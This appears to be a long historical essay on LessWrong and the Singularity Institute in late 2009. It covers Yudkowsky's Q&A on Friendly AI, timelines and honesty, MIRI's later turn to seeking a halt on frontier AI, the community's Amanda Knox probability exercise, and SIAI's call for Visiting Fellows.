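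The questioner had anticipated this and objected that Newton and Darwin helped bring us to the point where we can think sensibly about AI, so today's string theorists might also prove useful in ways nobody can foresee. Yudkowsky replied that you have to consider what one more person or dollar would achieve. Almost nobody was working on Friendly AI, so he argued that one more genius would do far more good there than in string theory. This could be right even if string theory has hidden uses, but only if the genius could make progress on Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky offered little evidence of that.

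Yudkowsky also thought that billions of dollars would harm the field by attracting prestigious people who couldn't tell when they were wrong and who would drown out everyone else. One commenter on the videos argued that other work on keeping humanity alive deserved support too, because SIAI might fail. Yudkowsky's answer allowed for little such support, although he admitted that hardly anyone, himself included, could live by that standard. He said he still held doors open for old ladies because he stopped working properly if he was an altruist only in theory.

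People in the thread also disagreed about who could work directly on Friendly AI. Michael Vassar, SIAI's president, wrote that almost no one could do this work or even recognise the people who could. A commenter replied that the field did not exist yet, so any good mathematician who understood the problem could contribute as well as anyone.

### Forecasts and progress

In question 17, a reader asked Yudkowsky when someone might develop a general AI that wasn't Friendly, and requested confidence intervals. Yudkowsky declined to give any because it felt like "pulling numbers out of thin air". Instead, he said that he didn't act as though he expected AI to kill him tomorrow, or as though humanity could safely take until 2050. He added that this wasn't a probability estimate either. Vassar did give estimates in the thread, putting the chance slightly below 10% by 2030 and slightly above 85% by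 2080, provided that civilisation carried on until then.

The reader had also asked who would build general AI. Yudkowsky first named academic researchers as the most likely, then corrected himself and put commercial developers above them. These included start-ups, hedge funds and companies such as Google that were improving their own AI or building strange new kinds. He ranked universities next because they could try speculative ideas, and then the military because it could hire clever people and give them plenty of computing power. He thought ordinary industrial companies, such as car makers, were unlikely to build it. He also thought it unlikely that general AI would evolve unplanned from simpler programs, since people trying to build it would succeed sooner.

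SIAI's own research was tiny by comparison. On a working day, Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff sat with their notebooks for two or three hours, broke for lunch, did the same again, and took the next day off. When asked in question 18 what he had achieved, Yudkowsky named TDT as the main result of the past five years that he was willing to discuss. In the past year, he and Herreshoff had found a way to state one problem precisely and explain why the obvious solution failed. They also had a workaround, but it lacked some of the properties they wanted. He considered this partial progress on understanding the problem, which they had not yet solved.

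Yudkowsky said he would rather not talk about most of the real progress. Commenters wondered why. One argued that an altruist should be pleased if somebody stole the work and finished a Friendly AI first. Another answered that most of the Friendly AI problem is building a general AI in a particular way, which suggests that the same results could help someone build an unfriendly one. That is a coherent reason for secrecy, but the secrecy left donors unable to judge the work they were funding.

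Question 11 was what would happen if a meteorite killed Yudkowsky. He answered that Vassar would take responsibility for the project and Herreshoff would have the job of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up. He said he knew of nobody yet who could replace him. Question 21 was about the most interesting person to attempt Friendly AI, and he chose Wei Dai as the one who had made interesting progress without SIAI's supervision. Dai had introduced UDT four months earlier.

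### Deception and conscious machines

Yudkowsky had once said that he wouldn't use a perfect persuasive trick to make people support SIAI. In question 23, a reader objected that if anything justifies winning by any means necessary, it is saving the world.

He answered from his own experience. He had started out wanting to build any powerful AI as fast as possible, and only later saw the danger. Because he had been honest with his supporters, he could tell them that he had been wrong and explain the new plan. If he had recruited them by promising that AI was bound to be harmless, changing course would have been much harder. He also said that he had pursued his first small doubt about safety largely because he owed it to his funders, especially Brian Atkins. MIRI (2024) likewise reports that Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human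 AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality.

This is a good argument for honesty in someone who may be badly wrong about the goal. It is weaker against someone who is sure of the goal and lies only about the means. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't tried it both ways. His best example of a ruthless altruist whose actions turned out well was Knut Haukelid, who sank a civilian ferry to keep heavy water from the Nazi nuclear programme. He didn't think that one case was enough to make him give up his ethics.

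Question 24 asked which physical processes have experiences that matter morally, and listed insects, Lego computers, short Python scripts and rocks among the candidates. Yudkowsky said that he didn't know. He was worried because the most accurate model of a person is probably a person too, so an AI that predicted people in enough detail might create and destroy conscious beings as it thought. In place of a theory he gave three warning signs that an AI might be conscious:

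- It learns through pleasure and pain, and can also reflect on its own thoughts.
- It cares for its own sake about how people treat it and about its place among them.
- It spontaneously starts talking about subjective experience or a sense of its own existence.

He meant these as a safety margin and thought a pocket calculator was probably not a concern. The last sign works best for an AI that has never been trained on what people write about consciousness. A chatbot trained on human writing can imitate such talk, so it is hard to tell when the talk is spontaneous.

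In question 29, a reader pressed further, asking what would follow if it were impossible to build a general mind that wasn't conscious. Yudkowsky said he hadn't considered this much, but he would look for designs that modelled other people in less detail. If the AI itself had to be conscious, he said, its makers should avoid causing it terrible pain and leave it able to become a good person and eventually a full citizen.

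### One room of rationalists

In question 19, a reader asked Yudkowsky how well he had succeeded in creating rationalists. He answered by describing one meeting, where the group faced the kind of problem that gives no immediate feedback when you say something stupid. People outside his circle rushed to propose complicated policies, while the LessWrong readers held back and broke the problem into pieces. He thought the LessWrong readers were obviously the ones who could make progress.

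This is weak evidence, because he knew who belonged to which group and judged them by a habit he had taught. He also didn't say whether the careful people went on to find a better answer. The reader who asked the question wanted to know how many rationalists there were, how good they were, and whether the methods would work outside a small clique.

In question 30 he picked the same habit, holding off on solutions until you understand the problem, as one of the two most useful techniques for everyday life. The other was to stop rewriting your past so that you were always right. A comment in the thread described experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner in which people managed complex systems. Those who received specific instructions did no better than those who didn't, and people improved only with practice, which suggests that reading such advice may not be enough. Yudkowsky was more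 cautious about children, saying in question 13 that parents should experiment with different approaches to find out which ones worked.

### The answers after 17 years

Yudkowsky was right to correct himself about who would build advanced AI, since commercial companies lead the field. According to the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned over what he saw as an irresponsible race towards self-improving superintelligence. Anthropic's alignment lead admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such systems with human values. Yudkowsky's remark about 2050 is too vague to be judged right or wrong. Vassar's estimate of less than 10% by 2030 looks much too low.

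The prediction about methods was less accurate. Companies built the leading systems without first having a precise theory of intelligence. They trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and much of the progress has come from using more computing power. The industry is also much larger than nine people in a basement. MIRI notes that by autumn 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees had joined calls for a possible slowdown. The reader who worried about the cost of hardware was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky, although nobody had to simulate a brain neuron by neuron.

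Yudkowsky could fairly reply that his standards were for a safe AI, and that he had expected careless people to build something cruder. He had also warned that rough experiments would become dangerous as computers improved. But he expected the cruder AI to come from somebody misusing a good theory. Instead, companies built powerful systems that even the people who train them don't fully understand.

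Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, no longer expects to build a Friendly AI before anyone else builds a dangerous one. MIRI (2025) says that technical research was its main focus from 2000 until about 2022, after which it turned to raising the alarm. By then Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had lost hope in the lines of research they had thought most promising. MIRI says it played a central part in creating the field of alignment, but concedes that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". People who took the advice in question 5 and donated helped pay for a new field of research, but not for the blueprint Yudkowsky had described.

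In 2010 Yudkowsky told viewers that without a precise theory "you're completely doomed", and this belief has hardly changed. MIRI (2026) says that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. The remedy is new, however, as MIRI (2024) adopted the aim of convincing the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, compares this with other courses, including light regulation and a stand-off in which countries sabotage one another's projects. It concludes that every course carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe except building the means to halt AI development and then using it.

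*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that would stop dangerous advances until development could go ahead without the risk of extinction, mainly by limiting the scale of AI training. MIRI's governance team has explained its choice of limit, which is measured in the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. Yudkowsky had dismissed size with a joke about Yoda, but it is now the main thing his organisation wants governments to control.

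Yudkowsky used to doubt that governments could do much. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview from before MIRI changed course, he told Horgan that he couldn't see how any reasonable law could delay AI for long on a planet full of computers. AI's dependence on large-scale computing partly answers that doubt, since inspectors would have to watch the largest data centres, not every laptop. That answer would fail if researchers learned to train equally capable systems with far less computing power. The draft treaty would also restrict some AI research.

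## How did LessWrong and the Singularity Institute carry on after the Sequences?

While Yudkowsky collected and answered questions, other people wrote most of LessWrong's posts, and few of their titles mention AI. The highest-scoring post from October is Hal Finney's *Dying Outside*, though readers can still vote on old posts, so its score today doesn't show how people received it in 2009. Finney, a programmer, had learned that he had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which paralyses the body but usually spares the mind. Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, asked in *Doing your good deed for the day* whether people who have done one good thing feel free to skip the next. Alicorn wrote about admitting that you have a problem, and HughRistik's post on interpersonal problems, published a day later, now has 575 comments.

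The LessWrong Wiki's list of posts for early November includes posts on decision theory and two by Wei Dai on Hanson's idea of "pre-rationality", a standard for judging where people's starting beliefs came from. Two more were about the misfortunes of the Large Hadron Collider, one of them Yudkowsky's *Hamster in Tutu Shuts Down Large Hadron Collider*. On 17 November Kaj Sotala raised the idea of a LessWrong article on the singularity. In December he published two posts asking whether the mental shortcuts that psychologists call biases, which LessWrong was founded on overcoming, are really faults.

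In October and November, Yudkowsky posted mainly short notices, quotations and links. He returned to essays on 4 December with *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective*, and LessWrong's December archive has five more posts by him from 19 to 22 December. Several concern people who hold unpopular views, and *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* discusses how to tell which of them reason well. Hanson had pressed him on much the same problem in the Q&A thread.

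### Open threads, meetups and karma

Each month a user opened a thread for remarks too short to need their own post. gwern opened October's, Warrigal November's and CannibalSmith December's. Readers also met in person that quarter, in places including New York, New Haven, Boston, Philadelphia, Auckland and Waterloo, Ontario, according to LessWrong's list of 2009 meetups. MBlume announced a shared calendar for meetups on 7 October.

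On 14 October Yudkowsky recommended PredictionBook, a website where people record predictions with probabilities and later check how they did. The aim is to be well calibrated, so that about 70% of the things you call 70% likely happen. Two posts in November offered calibration exercises, and at the end of the year Michael Vassar started a thread for New Year's predictions.

Readers kept order by voting. Yudkowsky had argued in April that good online communities die because they refuse to defend themselves, and that LessWrong's members had to defend theirs through karma. Users also needed a minimum amount of karma to publish a post. In *Karma Changes*, on 22 December, Yudkowsky announced that each vote on a post would now change its author's karma by ten points, which made posts more rewarding but riskier to write than comments.

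Voting didn't settle every dispute about how the site should work. On 17 December a user called PeterS posted a complaint that the site's editor had behaved inconsistently. The post has only four points from 34 votes, so readers evidently disagreed about it. About two hours after it appeared, Carl Shulman opened a thread for discussing the site itself.

### Readers as a jury

In early December an Italian court convicted two students, the American Amanda Knox and her then boyfriend Raffaele Sollecito, of murdering Knox's British flatmate, Meredith Kercher, in Perugia in 2007. A third person, Rudy Guede, had already been convicted in a separate trial. The verdict on Knox and Sollecito caused an international row, and a LessWrong user thought the case might be a good test of people's rationality.

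On 9 December, in *You Be the Jury*, komponisto (2009) linked to two websites, one fiercely in favour of the verdict and one fiercely against it. After reading as much as they needed, readers were to give a probability of guilt for each of the three people and guess how closely they agreed with komponisto, who did not reveal an opinion. komponisto asked them to do this before looking at anyone else's comments.

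The average estimate for Knox was 35%, but people reached their numbers in different ways. One reader who thought Knox innocent still answered 20%, because learning more about similar stories had reversed their opinion about one time in five. Another answered 5%, reasoning that a lone violent man is far more common than one joined by a couple he had never met. Some gave weight to the jury's verdict. A critic replied that a verdict this controversial provides almost no evidence, and someone else asked for data showing that controversial verdicts are wrong more often.

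Yudkowsky thought anyone above 15% was paying too much attention to other people's opinions. He accused them of privileging the hypothesis, his term for singling out one possibility before any evidence has pointed to it. Bayes' rule shows what he had in mind:

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if guilty ÷ probability of the evidence if innocent)

If, knowing only that Guede was involved, you gave one chance in a thousand that Knox had joined him, you could reach 35% only if you thought the remaining evidence was about 540 times more probable if she was guilty than if she was innocent. Reaching even 15% would take a ratio of about 176. The starting figure is only an illustration, but any low figure would also require strong evidence, and a suspicious manner or a muddled story isn't strong enough.

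### An hour on the internet

Four days later komponisto revealed the answer in *The Amanda Knox Test*, arguing that the court was badly wrong and most readers were still too suspicious. Komponisto reasoned that a murder leaves its clearest traces on and around the victim, so investigators should start there and work outwards. Guede's DNA was on and inside Kercher's body, and he had fled the country. In komponisto's view, nothing comparable pointed to the other two.

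The post compared kinds of evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possible suspects. DNA can supply about 30 bits, enough to pick out one person in a billion. A hunch about someone's behaviour supplies six or seven at best, enough to pick out one in about a hundred. The post therefore treated Knox's changing story and a three-second phone call as noise.

One step in this argument is too quick, because DNA can identify Guede almost beyond doubt without showing that he acted alone. Knox's guilt was improbable because such group killings are rare and there were no clear traces of her in the room, and those considerations amount to much less than 30 bits.

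The distrust of behaviour has held up better. The legal scholar Martha Grace Duncan had spent years studying people charged with murder or attempted murder who seemed indifferent to what had happened. In *What Not to Do When Your Roommate Is Murdered in Italy* (Duncan, 2017), she explains that she doubted they lacked remorse, because people may also seem cold when their feelings are too awful to bear.

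At first komponisto put the probability of Knox's guilt at about 0.001. Commenters objected that nobody could be so sure after a few hours of reading websites. One asked komponisto to justify a one-in-a-thousand chance that Guede was innocent without assuming that facts from the web were certain. The objection is strong, because if there is a 2% chance that your sources are so misleading that Knox is as likely to be guilty as not, your estimate of her guilt can't fall below 1%. By the next day komponisto had changed the figure to "0.01 or 0.1 at most" and admitted to overconfidence. The argument also persuaded at least one reader who had thought Knox guilty.

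### The rebuttal

Rolf Nelson, posting as rolf_nelson, wrote a reply but at first lacked the karma to publish it as a post. *Debunking komponisto on Amanda Knox* (2010) appeared at the start of February. Nelson believed Knox was guilty, but set out to show only that the December post was misleading. According to Nelson, komponisto had reduced the physical evidence to two disputed DNA samples, one from a bra clasp and one from a knife. The post had left out what the prosecution said about footprints, mixed bloodstains and a staged break-in.

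Readers voted the reply down. Several said that earlier threads had dealt with these points and that Nelson hadn't answered the counterarguments. Others disliked the title because it named an opponent. One reader, puzzled by the hostility, asked where anyone had answered the point about the clasp. Another supplied a report that the clasp also carried DNA from three unidentified people, which Nelson had denied.

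One critic argued that the case was a good test because you could probably get the right answer without examining the disputed evidence in detail. That is true only if you already know the evidence is too weak to overcome your starting odds, and Nelson wanted to argue about how strong it was.

Dai, who had no interest in the case and hadn't read the discussions, compared the two posts. At the time komponisto's had 29 points and Nelson's had −10, although Dai thought both had ignored arguments on the other side. Dai concluded that Nelson had forgotten to be much more careful when arguing against a majority. Some of the difference was surely due to Nelson not engaging with hundreds of earlier comments. But readers who demand more care from people they disagree with will find it harder to notice their own mistakes, and newcomers who didn't meet that demand lost karma.

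### The courts and the 2011 review

An appeals court overturned the murder convictions on 3 October 2011, after Knox had served four years of a 26-year sentence. Project Syndicate's *The Digital Trial* asked whether a graphic computer animation had helped to convict her. If so, spending longer on the case than LessWrong's readers was not purely an advantage for the jurors.

In March 2013 Italy's highest court annulled the acquittal. In *Justice Flunks Math* (2013), Schneps and Colmez used the ruling to criticise the courts' handling of probability. Knox and Sollecito were convicted again in 2014, but the highest court definitively acquitted them in 2015 (ANSA, 2019). Guede's conviction stood. According to OPB's *Amanda Knox re-convicted of slander in Italy over accusations in roommate's murder* (2024), the judges stated flatly that Knox and Sollecito had not committed the crime.

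In a separate case, the same court upheld Knox's conviction for wrongly accusing a bar owner, Patrick Lumumba, of the murder, according to Reuters' *Italy's top court upholds Amanda Knox slander conviction* (2025). A European court had found that Italy violated her rights during the night of questioning, when she had neither a lawyer nor a competent translator. That is another reason to give little weight to inconsistencies in what she told the police.

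After the 2011 acquittal, gwern (2011), in *Amanda Knox: post mortem*, collected the probabilities that readers had given under komponisto's two posts. The collection surprised gwern, who had remembered LessWrong as "a hive of Amanda fans". Without komponisto, and without Yudkowsky, who denied that 15% had been his own estimate, it contains 53 estimates of Knox's guilt:

| Probability that Knox was guilty | Readers |
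|---|---|
| 0–5% | 18 |
| 6–15% | 6 |
| 16–50% | 21 |
| Above 50% | 8 |

The average is 28% and the median 20%, both somewhat below the 35% from the original survey. More than half of the readers gave estimates above Yudkowsky's limit, but only eight thought Knox more likely guilty than not.

You can score a forecast by squaring its distance from the truth, so that 0 is perfect and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25. If we take the final acquittal as the truth, these readers scored 0.16 on average, while their average estimate, treated as a single forecast, scored 0.08. Under this rule, the average estimate of any group whose members disagree scores better than the members do on average, so the improvement is not evidence of the group's wisdom.

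In the comments on gwern's review, komponisto took the results as evidence that "Less Wrong is good at getting the right answer." The readers did better than the original court, but their judgments were not independent. They could often guess which answer komponisto favoured. One said later that komponisto was unlikely to have drawn attention to a verdict they agreed with. The order of reading also mattered. Another reader, who started with the website arguing for guilt, put the probability of guilt at 80% and lowered it only to 60% after reading the other side. Many people also moved towards innocence after seeing one another's comments. Good arguments could explain this, but so could a wish to agree with the group.

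Commenters also compared the estimates with karma. Nobody with more than about 1,100 points had put the probability of Knox's guilt above 50%, but karma accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

You also can't judge from a single trial who was well calibrated. If one in five similar defendants turned out to be guilty, the reader who answered 20% would be right and a reader who answered 1% would be far too confident. Deciding between them would take dozens of comparable cases, chosen by somebody who had no strong opinion about them, and komponisto already had a strong opinion about this one. One reader who had answered 50% still thought in 2011 that this was reasonable for somebody who knew so little. The exercise had led this reader to PredictionBook and other forecasting sites, where people can test their probabilities through repeated practice.

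### Salamon's call for Visiting Fellows

SIAI also used the forum to recruit people. In summer 2009, 15 LessWrong readers had lived together in a big house in Santa Clara, California, working on projects for the institute. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009), posted on 1 December, invited more people to come, this time on a rolling basis. Anna Salamon, who had written several of the site's posts on decision theory that August and September, said that working with this group had felt like learning to think.

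The projects were more varied than Yudkowsky's picture of a few mathematicians in a basement might suggest:

- research on decision theory, anthropic inference (reasoning from the fact that you exist to observe anything) and other "non-dangerous" parts of the foundations of AI;
- academic papers on AI risk, covering how fast AI might take off, the economics of AI software and which goals such systems could easily end up with;
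- popular writing and videos about AI risk, and the planning of a popular book;
- editing and publicising *The Uncertain Future*, a forecasting website;
- improving LessWrong's wiki and writing good posts for the forum.

The word "non-dangerous" fits the secrecy that Yudkowsky defended in the Q&A. SIAI evidently thought decision theory was safe for visitors to work on, and left other AI work off the public list. The papers would also help answer Hanson's complaint that Yudkowsky had never set out his case in a standard journal. Because forum posts counted as a project, SIAI was now prepared to house and feed people while they wrote for LessWrong.

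Salamon wanted people who could get things done, seriously wished to be rational, and were passionate about reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Brilliance at mathematics or philosophy was one of many further advantages, along with management experience, legal training, web design, extraversion and the ability to finish dull tasks reliably. She also wanted people who differed from the typical LessWrong reader and might notice what the others had missed. This was sensible for an institute that recruited from its own audience, though an advertisement on LessWrong was an odd way to reach such people.

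Applicants sent an email explaining their interest, their skills and the evidence for those skills, along with any project ideas they had. Salamon knew of capable people who had never written because they doubted their own ability. She wrote that such timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it", and argued that losing a good candidate was much worse for SIAI than reading one more application. One reader said SIAI was partly to blame for this timidity, complaining that an old page on its website had scared off capable people. By 2 December the call had brought in 19 emails.

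SIAI covered room and board, and airfare for those who needed it, but paid visitors nothing else. That kept each visit cheap and let SIAI try out people it couldn't have hired. It also favoured students and others who could go without a wage, and made the programme harder to join for the experienced managers and lawyers on Salamon's list. SIAI depended on donors even for these expenses. In the last week of December, Yudkowsky reminded LessWrong's readers of a $100,000 challenge grant and asked them to give before the year ended.
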